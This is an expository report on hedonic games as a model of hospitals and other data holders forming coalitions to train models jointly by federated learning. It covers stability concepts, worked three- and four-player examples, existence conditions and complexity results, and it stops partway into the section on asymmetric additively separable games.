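# Hedonic games as a model of collaboration between data holders

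## Preferences over groups and the meaning of a stable partition

A hedonic game is a mathematical model of how people or organisations sort themselves into groups. Every player ranks the groups it could belong to, and the ranking depends only on who the members are. The model comes from economics, where it has been used to describe clubs, research teams and coalition governments. In recent years computer scientists have applied it to organisations that hold data and could train a statistical model together.

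Three hospitals each want to predict how well a certain operation will work for a given patient. Each has only a few records of its own past operations, so a model fitted to them has a large random error, called variance, which depends on which patients happened to come in. If two hospitals train a model together, they have more records and the variance shrinks. But if the second hospital's patients are older, or its surgeons do the operation differently, the joint model falls somewhere between the truth for one hospital and the truth for the other. This systematic error is called bias. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) start from a very similar example and calculate the size of both errors exactly for simple estimation problems.

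The three hospitals can be divided into groups in five ways. All three can work alone, all three can train together, or any two can train together while the third works alone. Hospital 1 may prefer to partner with hospital 2 while hospital 2 prefers hospital 3, and nobody has the power to assign them to groups. Which of the five divisions would last depends a good deal on what an unhappy hospital is allowed to do and who can stop it.

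Hospitals rarely share patient records because of privacy, incompatible formats or file sizes. Federated learning lets them train a model together while the data stay with their holders, who share only model parameters or updates to them. In the simplest version, each hospital fits a model to its own records, and the group averages the resulting parameters, weighting each hospital by its number of records. If one hospital estimates a success rate of 0.6 from 100 operations and another estimates 0.8 from 300, the joint estimate is (100 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.8) / 400 = 0.75. Phone makers use federated learning for word prediction, where the raw text is both bulky and sensitive. The literature calls the participants clients, agents or players, but this report calls them all data holders. Each data holder gets a model whose quality depends on whose data went into it. Donahue and Kleinberg therefore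 treat the arrangement as a hedonic game, in which a data holder's cost is its expected error and depends only on who else is in its group.

### The model and its origin

A hedonic game has a finite set N of n players. A coalition is any non-empty subset of N, and the grand coalition is N itself. Each player i has a preference relation over the coalitions that contain i. The relation is complete, meaning that i can compare any two such coalitions, and transitive, meaning that if i likes S at least as much as T, and T at least as much as U, then i likes S at least as much as U. A player may be indifferent between coalitions. The outcome of the game is a partition π, which divides the players into coalitions so that each player is in exactly one, and π(i) denotes the coalition that contains player i.

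Player i judges a partition only by its own coalition, π(i). So if hospital 1 works alone, it is indifferent to whether hospitals 2 and 3 train together. Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, make this the defining feature of the model, which therefore leaves out any dependence between coalitions. This restriction matters if hospital 1 competes with the other two for patients. Hospital 1 may well be hurt when they have a better model, but a hedonic game in this strict sense cannot represent that harm. The members of a coalition also do not bargain over how to share its proceeds, because each coalition has a fixed value to each member.

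The founding paper, *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), used a slightly broader model than the name now covers, in which each player's utility depends on both the goods it consumes and the coalition it belongs to. It found that goods may have to pass from one coalition to another for the economy to reach an optimum. It also introduced two concepts of individual stability, for situations in which no one has both the incentive and the opportunity to change groups. Interest in the subject revived two decades later, when economists dropped the goods and kept only the groups. *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game* (Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, 2001) showed that even strong and simple restrictions on preferences do not guarantee a partition that no group wants to break up. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) gave the field its standard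 notions of stability against a single player's departure.

### Moves by a single player

The weakest demand on a partition is individual rationality: every player finds its coalition at least as good as being alone.

In a single-player move, player i leaves its coalition π(i) to join another coalition in π or to be alone, while everyone else stays put. A partition is Nash-stable if no player strictly prefers a coalition it could move to over its current one. This is a demanding standard because players can join a coalition even if its members don't want them.

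Other notions let some of the affected players veto a move, but only if it would make them strictly worse off. The veto can belong to members of the coalition that the mover joins, the coalition that it leaves, or both. Counting the notion without vetoes, this gives four in total.

| Notion | May members of the receiving coalition refuse? | May members left behind refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | no | no |
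| Individual stability | yes | no |
| Contractual Nash stability | no | yes |
| Contractual individual stability | yes | yes |

A partition is stable under a given notion if every move that would benefit a player is blocked by a refusal that the notion permits. Individual stability thus means that no player can gain by a move that leaves every member of the receiving coalition at least as well off. Contractual individual stability rules out such a move only if it also leaves every member of the player's old coalition at least as well off. In *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, Zech and Bullinger (2025) treat the four notions as extreme cases of a larger family with two quotas, one for each affected coalition. A quota is the share of non-indifferent members who must favour the move. Setting both quotas to zero gives Nash stability, setting both to one gives contractual individual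 stability, and a quota of one half lets a majority decide.

When more players can veto a move, fewer moves are possible, so stability is a weaker requirement. A Nash-stable partition is therefore both individually stable and contractually Nash-stable, and a partition with either of those properties is contractually individually stable. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025) note in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* that individual stability implies individual rationality as long as a player may always go off alone, since an empty coalition has no members to veto the move. This argument fails once the members left behind have a veto, and a player can then be stuck in a group it would rather leave.

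The row of the table that fits data holders depends on their contracts. Donahue and Kleinberg choose individual stability, under which a player may leave a group even if that harms those who stay, but may not join a group if that would harm any of its members. This seems about right for hospitals, since a consortium can turn down an applicant but would find it hard to make a member keep sending useful updates.

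All these notions assume that players are myopic, as Sung and Dimitrov (2005) stress in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*. A player compares its coalition just before a move with its coalition just after, without considering what the others may do next. A hospital with more foresight might decide against a move because it expects its new partners to leave within the month.

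### Moves by a group

Players can also leave together. A coalition blocks a partition if each member strictly prefers that coalition to their current one. The members may come from several coalitions, and the players they leave behind cannot stop them. A partition without a blocking coalition is core-stable, and the core is the set of all such partitions. Because a single player counts as a coalition, every core-stable partition is individually rational.

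The strict core is more demanding. It excludes any partition with a weakly blocking coalition, one in which no member loses and at least one gains. A partition is Pareto-optimal if no other partition makes some player better off and none worse off. Bullinger and Romen (2023) point out in *Stability in Online Coalition Formation* that every partition in the strict core is Pareto-optimal. If another partition improves on π for some player and harms nobody, that player's coalition in the other partition weakly blocks π. The converse fails because a weakly blocking coalition may harm outsiders when it leaves, so its existence does not rule out Pareto optimality.

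A partition in the strict core is in the core, because every blocking coalition is weakly blocking. It is also individually stable, because if player i gains by joining a coalition and no member is made worse off, that coalition with i added is weakly blocking. A partition in the core need not be individually stable, because a coalition blocks only if every member strictly gains, whereas a player can join a coalition whose members are indifferent.

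Suksompong (2018) notes in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* that neither core stability nor Nash stability implies the other. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 like the pair {1,2} best, the grand coalition second and any other arrangement less, while hospital 3 likes the grand coalition best. The grand coalition is then Nash-stable, because a single hospital can only go off alone, and none wants to. It is not core-stable, because hospitals 1 and 2 would both prefer to leave together.

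Of the four notions in the table, contractual individual stability is the only one that some partition satisfies in every hedonic game. To find such a partition, start from any partition and repeatedly let a player make a move that benefits it and to which both affected coalitions consent. Each move is a Pareto improvement, because the mover gains and nobody else loses, so the process never returns to an earlier partition. Since there are finitely many partitions, the process must stop, and it stops at one that is contractually individually stable. Every Pareto-optimal partition is also contractually individually stable, because it allows no such move. Sung and Dimitrov, who use this argument to prove a somewhat stronger result, bound the number of steps. Each of the n players belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible coalitions and so can improve its position at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 times, which gives at most n(2ⁿ⁻¹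 − 1) steps in all. If the process starts with everyone alone, the final partition is also individually rational, because no step makes anybody worse off.

### The pursuit game

The smallest game without a Nash-stable partition has two players. Player 2 wants to be with player 1, and player 1 prefers to be alone. Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga (2011), in *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players*, call it the stalker game; the name used here is "pursuit game". A small clinic and a large hospital could be in this position if the hospital has enough records of its own and data from the clinic's unusual patients would only make the hospital's model worse.

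Neither of the two possible partitions is Nash-stable. If both players are alone, player 2 gains by joining player 1, and if they are together, player 1 gains by leaving. The players could therefore alternate between the two partitions forever.

Player 2 can no longer follow player 1 if the members of a group can refuse a newcomer who would make them worse off. When both are alone, player 2 wants to join player 1, but player 1 would be worse off and refuses. The partition into two singletons is therefore individually stable. It is also core-stable. The pair {1,2} does not block it, because player 1 would be worse off, and neither player can gain by forming a singleton, since both are already alone. The partition is in the strict core for the same reasons.

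A veto over leaving gives the opposite result. When the players are together, player 1 would rather be alone, but player 2 would be worse off if player 1 left and may refuse. The pair is therefore both contractually Nash-stable and contractually individually stable. Whether the hospital and the clinic end up together depends on which of them holds the veto as well as on their preferences.

### A game in which the notions disagree

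Sung and Dimitrov give a three-player example in which almost every notion selects a different set of partitions. The players can be read as hospitals. Hospital 1 benefits from the records of hospital 2 but not from those of hospital 3. It ranks {1,2} first, then being alone, then the grand coalition of all three, and last the pair {1,3}. Hospitals 2 and 3 want as many partners as possible, so each ranks the grand coalition first and being alone last, and is indifferent between its two possible pairs.

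| Partition | Nash-stable | Individually stable | Contractually individually stable | Core-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | no | no | no | no |
| {1,2}, {3} | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {1,3}, {2} | no | no | no | no |
| {1}, {2,3} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {1,2,3} | no | no | yes | no |

The partition {1,2}, {3} is individually stable but not Nash stable, because hospital 3 wants to join the pair and hospital 1 would refuse. In {1}, {2,3}, no hospital gains by moving, because hospital 1 prefers being alone to a group of three, and hospitals 2 and 3 would gain nothing by pairing with hospital 1 instead. In the grand coalition, hospital 1 wants to leave, and only a veto by hospitals 2 and 3 can keep it there. The strict core is empty because hospital 2 is indifferent between its two possible partners. Whichever one it is with, the other would gain by pairing with it, and hospital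 2 would lose nothing by switching.

### The three-player cycle

A still more awkward game appears throughout the literature, and Aziz and Savani use it as their running example. Three players all like pairs, and their favourite partners run in a circle:

- Player 1 ranks {1,2} first, then {1,3}, then being alone, then all three together.
- Player 2 ranks {2,3} first, then {1,2}, then being alone, then all three together.
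- Player 3 ranks {1,3} first, then {2,3}, then being alone, then all three together.

Each ranking is consistent on its own, but the three together leave no partition stable. In each of the five partitions, some data holder would prefer to move, and those it would join would welcome it.

| Partition | A tempting move | Receiving side | Those left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 joins 2 | 2 gains | nobody |
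| {1,2,3} | 1 goes alone | nobody to ask | 2 and 3 gain |
| {1,2}, {3} | 2 joins 3 | 3 gains | 1 loses |
| {2,3}, {1} | 3 joins 1 | 1 gains | 2 loses |
| {1,3}, {2} | 1 joins 2 | 2 gains | 3 loses |

The second column shows that no partition is Nash-stable. No partition is individually stable either, since in every row no member of the coalition being joined objects to the move. In every row, all members of the coalition formed by the move strictly gain, so that coalition blocks the partition. The core is therefore empty, and so is the strict core. In the last three rows the moves form a cycle, from {1,2} to {2,3} to {1,3} and back to {1,2}. In each of these pairs, one member has its first choice and the other its second, and the member with its second choice always leaves.

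As the last column shows, a stable partition exists if players can stop a partner from leaving. In the partition with {1,2} and {3}, player 1 has its favourite partner and will not move, and player 3 would rather be alone than join the pair. Only player 2 wants to move, to join player 3, and this would leave player 1 worse off. If player 1 can block the move, the partition is contractually individually stable. By symmetry, so are the two other partitions into a pair and a singleton. The partitions in the first two rows are not, because each has a player who wants to make a move that nobody else has a reason to block.

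This is a weak form of stability. The pair {1,2} survives only because player 1 can block a change that players 2 and 3 both want, and the notion gives no reason to expect that pair rather than either of the other two. It also requires enforcement. Three hospitals could sign a contract that forbids withdrawal without consent, but if each can stop sending updates at will, the example predicts no lasting arrangement. Much of the theory consists of conditions on preferences that rule out such cycles. The simplest is that, for any two coalitions, all players who belong to both rank them the same way.

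### Why a full list of preferences is out of reach

With three players, each belongs to four possible coalitions and there are five partitions, so it is easy to list them all. With n players, each belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, so each player's list doubles in length with every added player. Ten players have 512 coalitions each to rank. Thirty players have 536,870,912 each, or about 16 billion entries in total. Ranking is even harder for data holders, because the reliable way to find out what a coalition is worth is to train a model with its data.

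Researchers therefore use compact classes of game, in which a few numbers per player determine the whole ranking. In an additively separable game, for instance, each player assigns a fixed value to every other player and values a coalition at the sum of its other members' values, so a game with thirty players needs 870 numbers. In other classes, a player's ranking depends only on its best or worst partner, the average value of its partners, or the size of the group. Compactness limits which preferences the model can express. Suksompong shows that any hedonic game can be represented if players assign values to every subgroup of their coalition instead of to single partners, but each player must then supply 2ⁿ⁻¹ numbers again.

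Finding a stable partition can be hard even when the preferences have a compact description, and complexity theory provides terms for the degree of difficulty. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete (read "sigma-two-p-complete") if it is among the hardest questions of the form "is there a choice that withstands every possible objection?"

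Nash stability is easier to check than core stability. To check that a partition is Nash-stable, it is enough to consider each player and each coalition it could join, which for thirty players means fewer than a thousand comparisons. Checking core stability may require examining every coalition that could block the partition, and thirty players can form more than a billion coalitions. According to Bullinger and colleagues, in additively separable games it is NP-complete to decide whether a Nash-stable, an individually stable or a contractually Nash-stable partition exists, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed partition can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which reflects the harder check. A contractually individually stable partition always exists and can be found in polynomial time.

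Two more terms describe how hard it is to find a solution that is certain to exist. A problem is PLS-complete if it is among the hardest problems of finding a solution that no single small change improves, where each improving step is quick to find but the number of steps may be enormous. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium between two players who may randomise their choices. Such an equilibrium always exists, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Zech and Bullinger studied additively separable games in which everyone starts alone and players make mutually agreed moves. A stable partition can always be reached in a number of moves proportional to the number of players, but players who take whichever permitted move comes first may need exponentially many.

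Hardness proofs use small games like the pursuit game and the cycle as components. Aziz and colleagues, for example, start from a logical formula and turn each of its clauses into a player who pursues one common target. They arrange the remaining preferences so that a Nash-stable partition exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, and deciding that is a classic NP-hard problem. Zech and Bullinger show that in three of the main compact classes, a single example without a stable partition is enough to make it computationally hard to decide whether players who keep making moves that benefit them can reach a stable partition, or whether they must.

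## Games in which some group is best for all its members

In the three-player cycle, every pair has a member who would rather be in another pair, so no pair is stable. A core-stable partition is guaranteed to exist if every non-empty set of players instead contains a group that all its members like at least as much as any other group they could form within that set. Banerjee and colleagues call this condition the top coalition property.

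### Forming the best group first

Take any non-empty set V of players. A top coalition of V is a group inside V that each of its members likes at least as much as any other group inside V that it could belong to. A game has the top coalition property if every such V has a top coalition. These games always have a core-stable partition, and a short procedure finds one:

1. Find a top coalition of the set of all players and let it form.
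2. Remove its members and find a top coalition of the players who remain.
3. Repeat until nobody is left.

No coalition T can block the result. Let i be a member of T whose group formed earliest. Every member of T was still present when that group formed, so T was open to i. But i's group was a top coalition at that moment, so i likes it at least as much as T. Player i therefore gains nothing by leaving for T, so T does not block.

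If no player is ever indifferent between two coalitions, this partition is the only one in the core. The first group must be part of any core-stable partition, because otherwise its members would all leave to form it. The same then holds for the second group, and so on.

Checking the property in full means examining every set V, and there are as many of these as there are coalitions. The procedure and its proof need a top coalition only in the rounds that are run, and there is at most one round per player. One can therefore run the procedure without checking the property first. If some round has no top coalition, the procedure stops, but the core may still be non-empty.

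### One ranking for everybody

The common ranking property is the simplest way to satisfy the condition. It requires a single ranking of all coalitions that agrees with every player's preferences. The top coalition of any set V is then the highest-ranked group inside V. Agreement among players about each pair of coalitions they share is not enough, because the players in the three-player cycle agree in this way and the core is still empty. Player 1 puts {1,2} above {1,3}, player 3 puts {1,3} above {2,3}, and player 2 puts {2,3} above {1,2}, so no single ranking fits all three.

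Dimitrov (2005), in *On top coalitions, common rankings, and semistrict core stability*, traces the property to Farrell and Scotchmer, who in 1988 studied partnerships that divide their earnings equally. If a group S earns a surplus v(S) and shares it equally, each member gets v(S)/|S|, where |S| is the number of members. Everyone in the group gets the same amount, so this amount ranks the coalitions for all players at once. Suppose three hospitals could earn the following:

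| Group | Joint surplus | Share of each member |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 24 | 12 |
| {1} | 11 | 11 |
| {2} | 10 | 10 |
| {1,2,3} | 27 | 9 |
| {1,3} | 16 | 8 |
| {2,3} | 14 | 7 |
| {3} | 2 | 2 |

Hospitals 1 and 2 form a pair and hospital 3 stays alone. The three earn 26 in total, although the grand coalition would earn 27. Hospital 3 would add 3 to the pair's surplus, more than the 2 it earns alone, but equal division would give it 9 and reduce its partners' shares from 12 to 9 each. If the hospitals could negotiate, hospital 3 might accept 2.5, leaving 12.25 for each of the others, and all three would gain. Equal division rules this out, so a core-stable partition can produce less than the maximum total surplus.

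The coalitions in the table are ranked in the same order as in an example by Suksompong that has no Nash-stable partition. If hospital 3 is alone, it gains by joining any existing group. If it has a partner, that partner would rather be alone.

A consortium satisfies the common ranking property if its members all use one model and judge it by its score on the same test, because every member then gets the same score. Hospitals that judge the model on their own patients may well disagree about which of two groups is better.

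When groups tie for first place, the procedure can produce a partition that is not individually stable. Suppose {1,2} and the grand coalition share first place in the common ranking, and hospital 3 likes being alone least. If the procedure forms {1,2}, hospital 3 can still join without harming anybody. Suksompong avoids this by choosing the largest group whenever several tie for first place, which makes the result both core-stable and individually stable. A player cannot gain by going alone or by joining a group that formed after its own, because those options were open when its own group formed. If it tries to join a group that formed earlier, the members refuse because the enlarged group must rank strictly lower, or the procedure would have chosen it instead.

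The remedy depends on the common ranking. Suksompong gives a game that has only the top coalition property, in which players 1 and 2 are again indifferent between {1,2} and the grand coalition, but player 3 most prefers to be in a pair. The grand coalition is not a top coalition because player 3 does not like it best, so the procedure has to form {1,2}, and player 3 can still join without harming players 1 and 2. The grand coalition is both core-stable and individually stable in this game, but the procedure does not produce it.

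Even a common ranking does not guarantee a partition in the strict core. Suppose each of three players gets 1 from any pair they belong to and 0 from anything else. Whichever pair forms, the player left out can pair with one of its members instead, gaining 1 while that member loses nothing. Dimitrov shows that the top coalition property does guarantee a partition in what he calls the semistrict core, which is somewhat stronger than core stability.

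### Judging a group by the best partners in it

The conditions so far concern how the players' preferences fit together. *Researching with Whom?* (Alcalde and Revilla, 2003) instead restricts each player's preferences separately. Its motivating example is researchers choosing co-authors. A chemist might need one good biologist and one good statistician, and would see any further members as people to share the credit with.

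For each coalition X that contains player i, consider all the groups inside X that i could belong to, including X itself. Preferences satisfy top responsiveness if they meet three requirements:

- One of these groups is strictly better for i than all the others. This is i's choice set in X.
- If i prefers its choice set in X to its choice set in Y, it prefers X to Y.
- If the two choice sets are the same and X is a proper subset of Y, i prefers X.

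The three-player cycle violates the second requirement. Player 1 would have to prefer the grand coalition to {1,3}, because the grand coalition contains player 1's favourite pair, {1,2}. But player 1 ranks the grand coalition last.

To find a stable partition, Alcalde and Revilla devised the top covering algorithm. Dimitrov and Sung (2006), in *Top Responsiveness and Nash Stability in Coalition Formation Games*, use a simpler version that always gives the same result. Consider four hospitals, each of which prefers any partner to being alone and ranks the others as follows:

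| Hospital | Partners, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 |

Each hospital compares two groups by the best partner it would have in each, and prefers the smaller group if the best partner is the same. The algorithm then runs like this:

1. Each hospital points to the other members of its choice set. Hospital 1 points to 2, 2 points to 3, 3 points to 1, and 4 also points to 1.
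2. For each hospital, collect everyone it reaches by following the arrows. Starting from 1, 2 or 3 gives {1,2,3}. Starting from 4 gives all four hospitals.
3. Form the smallest of these collections, {1,2,3}.
4. Remove its members and start again with the rest, working out new choice sets because some favourite partners may have gone. Only hospital 4 is left, and it stays alone.

None of the first three hospitals gets its favourite pair. Hospital 1 wants to drop hospital 3, but hospital 2 wants to keep it. Each hospital is in the group because another member wants it there, and this keeps the group together even though their preferences form a cycle.

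To prove that no coalition T blocks, we again consider a member j of T whose group S formed earliest. All of T was present when S formed, and S contains j's choice set among everyone then present. So j can prefer T only if T also contains that choice set. The players in that set are also members of S, so the same argument applies to them, to the players in their choice sets, and so on, until T contains all of S. But then j has the same choice set in both groups, and by the third requirement it does not prefer the larger one. Dimitrov and Sung report the stronger result that the partition lies in the strict core, so it is also individually stable.

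Alcalde and Revilla also ask whether players would report their preferences honestly to an office that assigns the groups. They give an example with three players:

- Player 1 ranks {1,2} first, then all three together, then being alone, then {1,3}.
- Player 2 ranks {2,3} first, then all three together, then being alone, then {1,2}.
- Player 3 ranks {1,3} first, then all three together, then {2,3}, then being alone.

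No group is a top coalition of the three players, but the core contains two partitions: the grand coalition, and {1} with {2,3}. If the office chose {1} and {2,3}, player 3 could claim that it would rather be alone than with player 2. The grand coalition, which player 3 prefers to {2,3}, would then be the only core-stable partition. The top covering algorithm chooses the grand coalition when all players report truthfully. Alcalde and Revilla prove that, for top-responsive preferences, this algorithm is the only rule that always picks a core-stable partition and under which no player can gain by lying.

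The second requirement, that no number of unhelpful members can outweigh one better partner, is the least plausible for data holders. If hospitals average their estimates into one model, twenty hospitals with very different patients could easily cancel the benefit of one ideal partner. The requirement is more plausible if each hospital can ignore the contributions it does not want and loses little from each extra member.

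Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, study the pessimistic counterpart, bottom responsiveness, which Suzuki and Sung had introduced. A player judges a coalition first by the worst group inside it. If two coalitions have a worst group in common, the player likes the larger coalition at least as much. A hospital has such preferences if one incompatible partner makes any group unacceptable to it but it always welcomes compatible partners. Aziz and Brandl prove that these games always have a partition that is both core-stable and individually stable. Starting with everyone alone and letting players move to groups that accept them leads to an individually stable partition. Each mover ends up in a larger group than the one it left, so each move raises the list of group sizes, sorted from largest to smallest, in dictionary order. The moves must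 therefore end.

Aziz and Brandl left open how hard it is to test a game for either kind of responsiveness when each player lists the coalitions it finds acceptable. No test is needed if the preferences come from a rule that guarantees the condition, such as the ranking of partners in the four-hospital example.

### Balanced families of coalitions

Another approach uses balanced families of coalitions, in which the coalitions may overlap. A family is balanced if each coalition in it can be given a positive weight so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to one. The weights can be read as shares of each player's time. Any partition is balanced, with a weight of one for each group. The three pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are also balanced, with a weight of one half each, because every player can spend half its time with each of the other two. But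 no partition of the three players can be formed from these pairs alone.

In 1967 the economist Herbert Scarf proved a general theorem about when the core is non-empty in games where each coalition can secure certain payoffs for its members. Suppose a list gives one payoff for each player, and every coalition in some balanced family could secure the listed payoffs for its own members. If all the players together can achieve every such list, the core is non-empty.

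In a hedonic game, a coalition gives each member a fixed value. If every coalition in a family can secure the same list of values, that list gives each player at most its value for the coalition it likes least among those in the family that contain it. All the players together can achieve any partition. Scarf's test therefore becomes the ordinal balance condition of Bogomolnaia and Jackson, which requires that for every balanced family, some partition gives each player a coalition it likes at least as much as its least preferred coalition in the family that contains it.

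A family that contains a partition meets the condition automatically. With three players, this leaves only the family of all three pairs to check, so some partition must give each player a coalition they like at least as much as the less attractive of their two pairs. The three-player cycle fails because any pair leaves one player alone and everyone ranks the grand coalition last. Alcalde and Revilla's three-player game passes because everyone ranks the grand coalition above their less attractive pair. Checking the condition quickly becomes more work as players are added. Five players have 31 coalitions, which can form more than two billion families.

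Ordinal balance is sufficient but not necessary for a core-stable partition to exist. *Balanced Coalitional Matchings* (Cesco, 2010) discusses a counterexample from Banerjee and colleagues. Players 1 and 2 each rank {1,2} first, their pair with player 3 second, the grand coalition third and being alone last. Player 3 ranks {1,3} first, then {2,3}, the grand coalition and being alone. The top coalition procedure gives {1,2} and {3}, which is core-stable. But no partition puts every player in a coalition they like at least as much as the less preferred of their two pairs, so the game has the top coalition property without being ordinally balanced.

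*The core-partition of a hedonic game* (Iehlé, 2007) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a non-empty core, called pivotal balancedness. The condition assigns each coalition a non-empty set of key players from among its members. When one checks whether a family is balanced, a coalition's weight counts only for its key players. The core is non-empty exactly when one can choose the key players so that every family balanced in this sense passes the same test as before. In the counterexample, let player 1 be the key player of {1,3}, player 2 the key player of {2,3}, and players 1 and 2 the key players of the grand coalition. In the other coalitions, everyone is a key player. Player 3 is then a key player only when alone, so every balanced family must include {3}. The partition {1,2} and {3} therefore passes the test for every balanced family, because players 1 and 2 are in their favourite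 coalition and player 3 is in {3}, which belongs to every such family.

Iehlé's condition holds whenever there is a core-stable partition π. Let the key players of each coalition be the members who like their group in π at least as much as the coalition itself. Every coalition has at least one such member, since otherwise it would block π. In any family that is balanced in the new sense, each player is a key player of some coalition, and so likes its group in π at least as much as that coalition. But choosing key players this way requires a core-stable partition. Cesco noted in 2010 that nobody knew an effective procedure for finding suitable key players without one. The condition explains why the core is or is not empty, but it does not provide a quick test of whether it is.

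Balance is easier to guarantee when only some groups can form. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) deals with players in a network who can form a group only if its members are connected. If the network is a tree, meaning that it has no loops, every balanced family of connected groups contains a partition, so the core is non-empty whatever the players prefer. If hospital 2 has data agreements with hospitals 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 have none with each other, the pair {1,3} cannot form and the cycle of three pairs disappears. The shape of the tree affects the number of connected groups, and therefore the amount of computation. Thirty hospitals in a line have only 465 connected groups, but if one hospital is linked to each of the other 29, there are more than 536 million.

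### Nash stability needs mutual wishes

None of these conditions guarantees a Nash-stable partition. The pursuit game satisfies all of them, since its common ranking is {1}, then {1,2}, then {2}, and its two players form a tree, but it has no Nash-stable partition. The conditions ensure that the members of some group will want to stay together, but outsiders may still want to join them.

Sometimes Nash-stable and core-stable partitions both exist, but no partition is both. Suksompong's example has five players, who each get 2 in a pair, 1 in a group of three and 0 otherwise. A core-stable partition has no group of three or more, because two of the group's members would leave to form a pair. Since five is odd, one player is then alone and would gain by joining a pair, so the partition is not Nash-stable. A group of three alongside a pair is Nash-stable, but it is not core-stable, because two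 members of the group of three would leave to form a pair.

Dimitrov and Sung add to top responsiveness a condition called mutuality, which requires that in any coalition containing both i and j, player i is in j's choice set exactly when j is in i's. The top covering algorithm then gives a Nash-stable partition. A player has no reason to join a group that formed after its own, because its own group already contains its choice set among everyone who was left at the time. It also has no reason to join a group that formed earlier, because no member of that group has the player in its choice set. By mutuality, none of them is in the player's choice set either, so joining is no better than being alone. Aziz and Brandl prove that the partition remains stable even when several players can move at once without anyone's permission.

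Mutuality is a strong requirement. If each of three hospitals has one favourite among the other two, at least one is not the favourite of the hospital it prefers. The requirement is easier to meet if hospitals only divide the others into friends and enemies, friendship is mutual, and one more friend outweighs any number of enemies. The algorithm then puts together all hospitals linked by a chain of friendships, so a hospital with a single friend may end up in a large group in which all the others are its enemies. Two hospitals could well be friends in this sense if their patients fill the gaps in each other's records, but a small clinic could not be friends with a large hospital that has nothing to learn from it.

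## Games in which each partner has a fixed value

A hospital that sorts the others into friends and enemies in effect gives each of them one of two numbers. In an additively separable game, player i's value for player j, written vᵢ(j), can be any number, including a negative one. A player's value for its coalition is the sum of its values for the other members, so a player alone gets 0.

A partner is therefore worth the same whoever else is in the group. This rules out the three-player cycle, in which player 1 prefers a pair with either player 2 or player 3 to being alone. In an additive game it would like the grand coalition even more, but it ranks the grand coalition last. The assumption also fits pooled data poorly. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of records, so if three similar hospitals have 100 records each, the first partner removes half of a hospital's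 variance and the second removes only another sixth of the original amount. An additive game gives both partners the same value. It is a better approximation when partners hold different kinds of data, such as records of elderly patients from one and records of a rare complication from another.

### Symmetric values and the potential function

The values are symmetric if vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i) for every pair, so each pair has a single value vᵢⱼ. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that every symmetric game has a Nash-stable partition. Their proof uses a potential function, which assigns each partition a number that rises whenever a player gains by moving. Here that number is the sum of the values of all pairs that share a coalition.

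Suppose three hospitals have the values v₁₂ = 3, v₁₃ = 2 and v₂₃ = −4. Their utilities are as follows:

| Partition | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| {1,2,3} | 5 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Each hospital starts alone. Hospital 3 gains 2 by joining hospital 1, and the potential rises from 0 to 2. Hospital 1 then leaves to join hospital 2, where it gets 3 instead of 2, and the potential rises to 3. No hospital can now gain by moving. Hospitals 1 and 2 would each lose by leaving, and hospital 3 would get 2 − 4 = −2 by joining them.

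The argument is the same for any symmetric game. When player i moves from coalition S to coalition T, only the pairs that include i change. The potential loses the values of i's pairs in S, which add up to i's old utility, and gains the values of i's pairs in T, which add up to i's new utility. So the potential rises by exactly what i gains. Since there are finitely many partitions, any sequence of improving moves must end at a Nash-stable partition.

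The players' utilities add up to twice the potential, because each pair counts once for each of its members. The partition with the highest total utility is therefore always Nash-stable. Because values are symmetric, a player who moves gains as much as all the other players combined. When hospital 1 switches partners, hospital 2 gains 3 and hospital 3 loses 2, for a net gain of 1, and hospital 1 also gains 1.

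The moves may end at a partition much worse than the best one. Suppose four hospitals have v₁₂ = v₃₄ = 1, v₁₃ = v₂₄ = 3 and v₁₄ = v₂₃ = −3. If they start in the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}, each gets 1. A hospital that joined the other pair would get 3 − 3 = 0, so none of them moves. Each would get 3 in the pairs {1,3} and {2,4}, but reaching those pairs takes a joint move.

Symmetry is a little less restrictive than it looks, because multiplying all of one player's values by the same positive number does not change its ranking. If hospital 1 gave its partners 30 and 20 instead of 3 and 2, the same partitions would be stable. Pair values must still account for everything a group produces. *On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (Hasan, Gorce and Altman, 2014) uses such values to divide a group's earnings, and describes this requirement as very restrictive and rarely true of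 real problems.

### Games without symmetry

The pursuit game is additively separable, with v₂(1) = 1 and v₁(2) = −1, and it has no Nash-stable partition. Its two players disagree about whether they should be together, but a game can lack a stable partition even if every two players agree about that.

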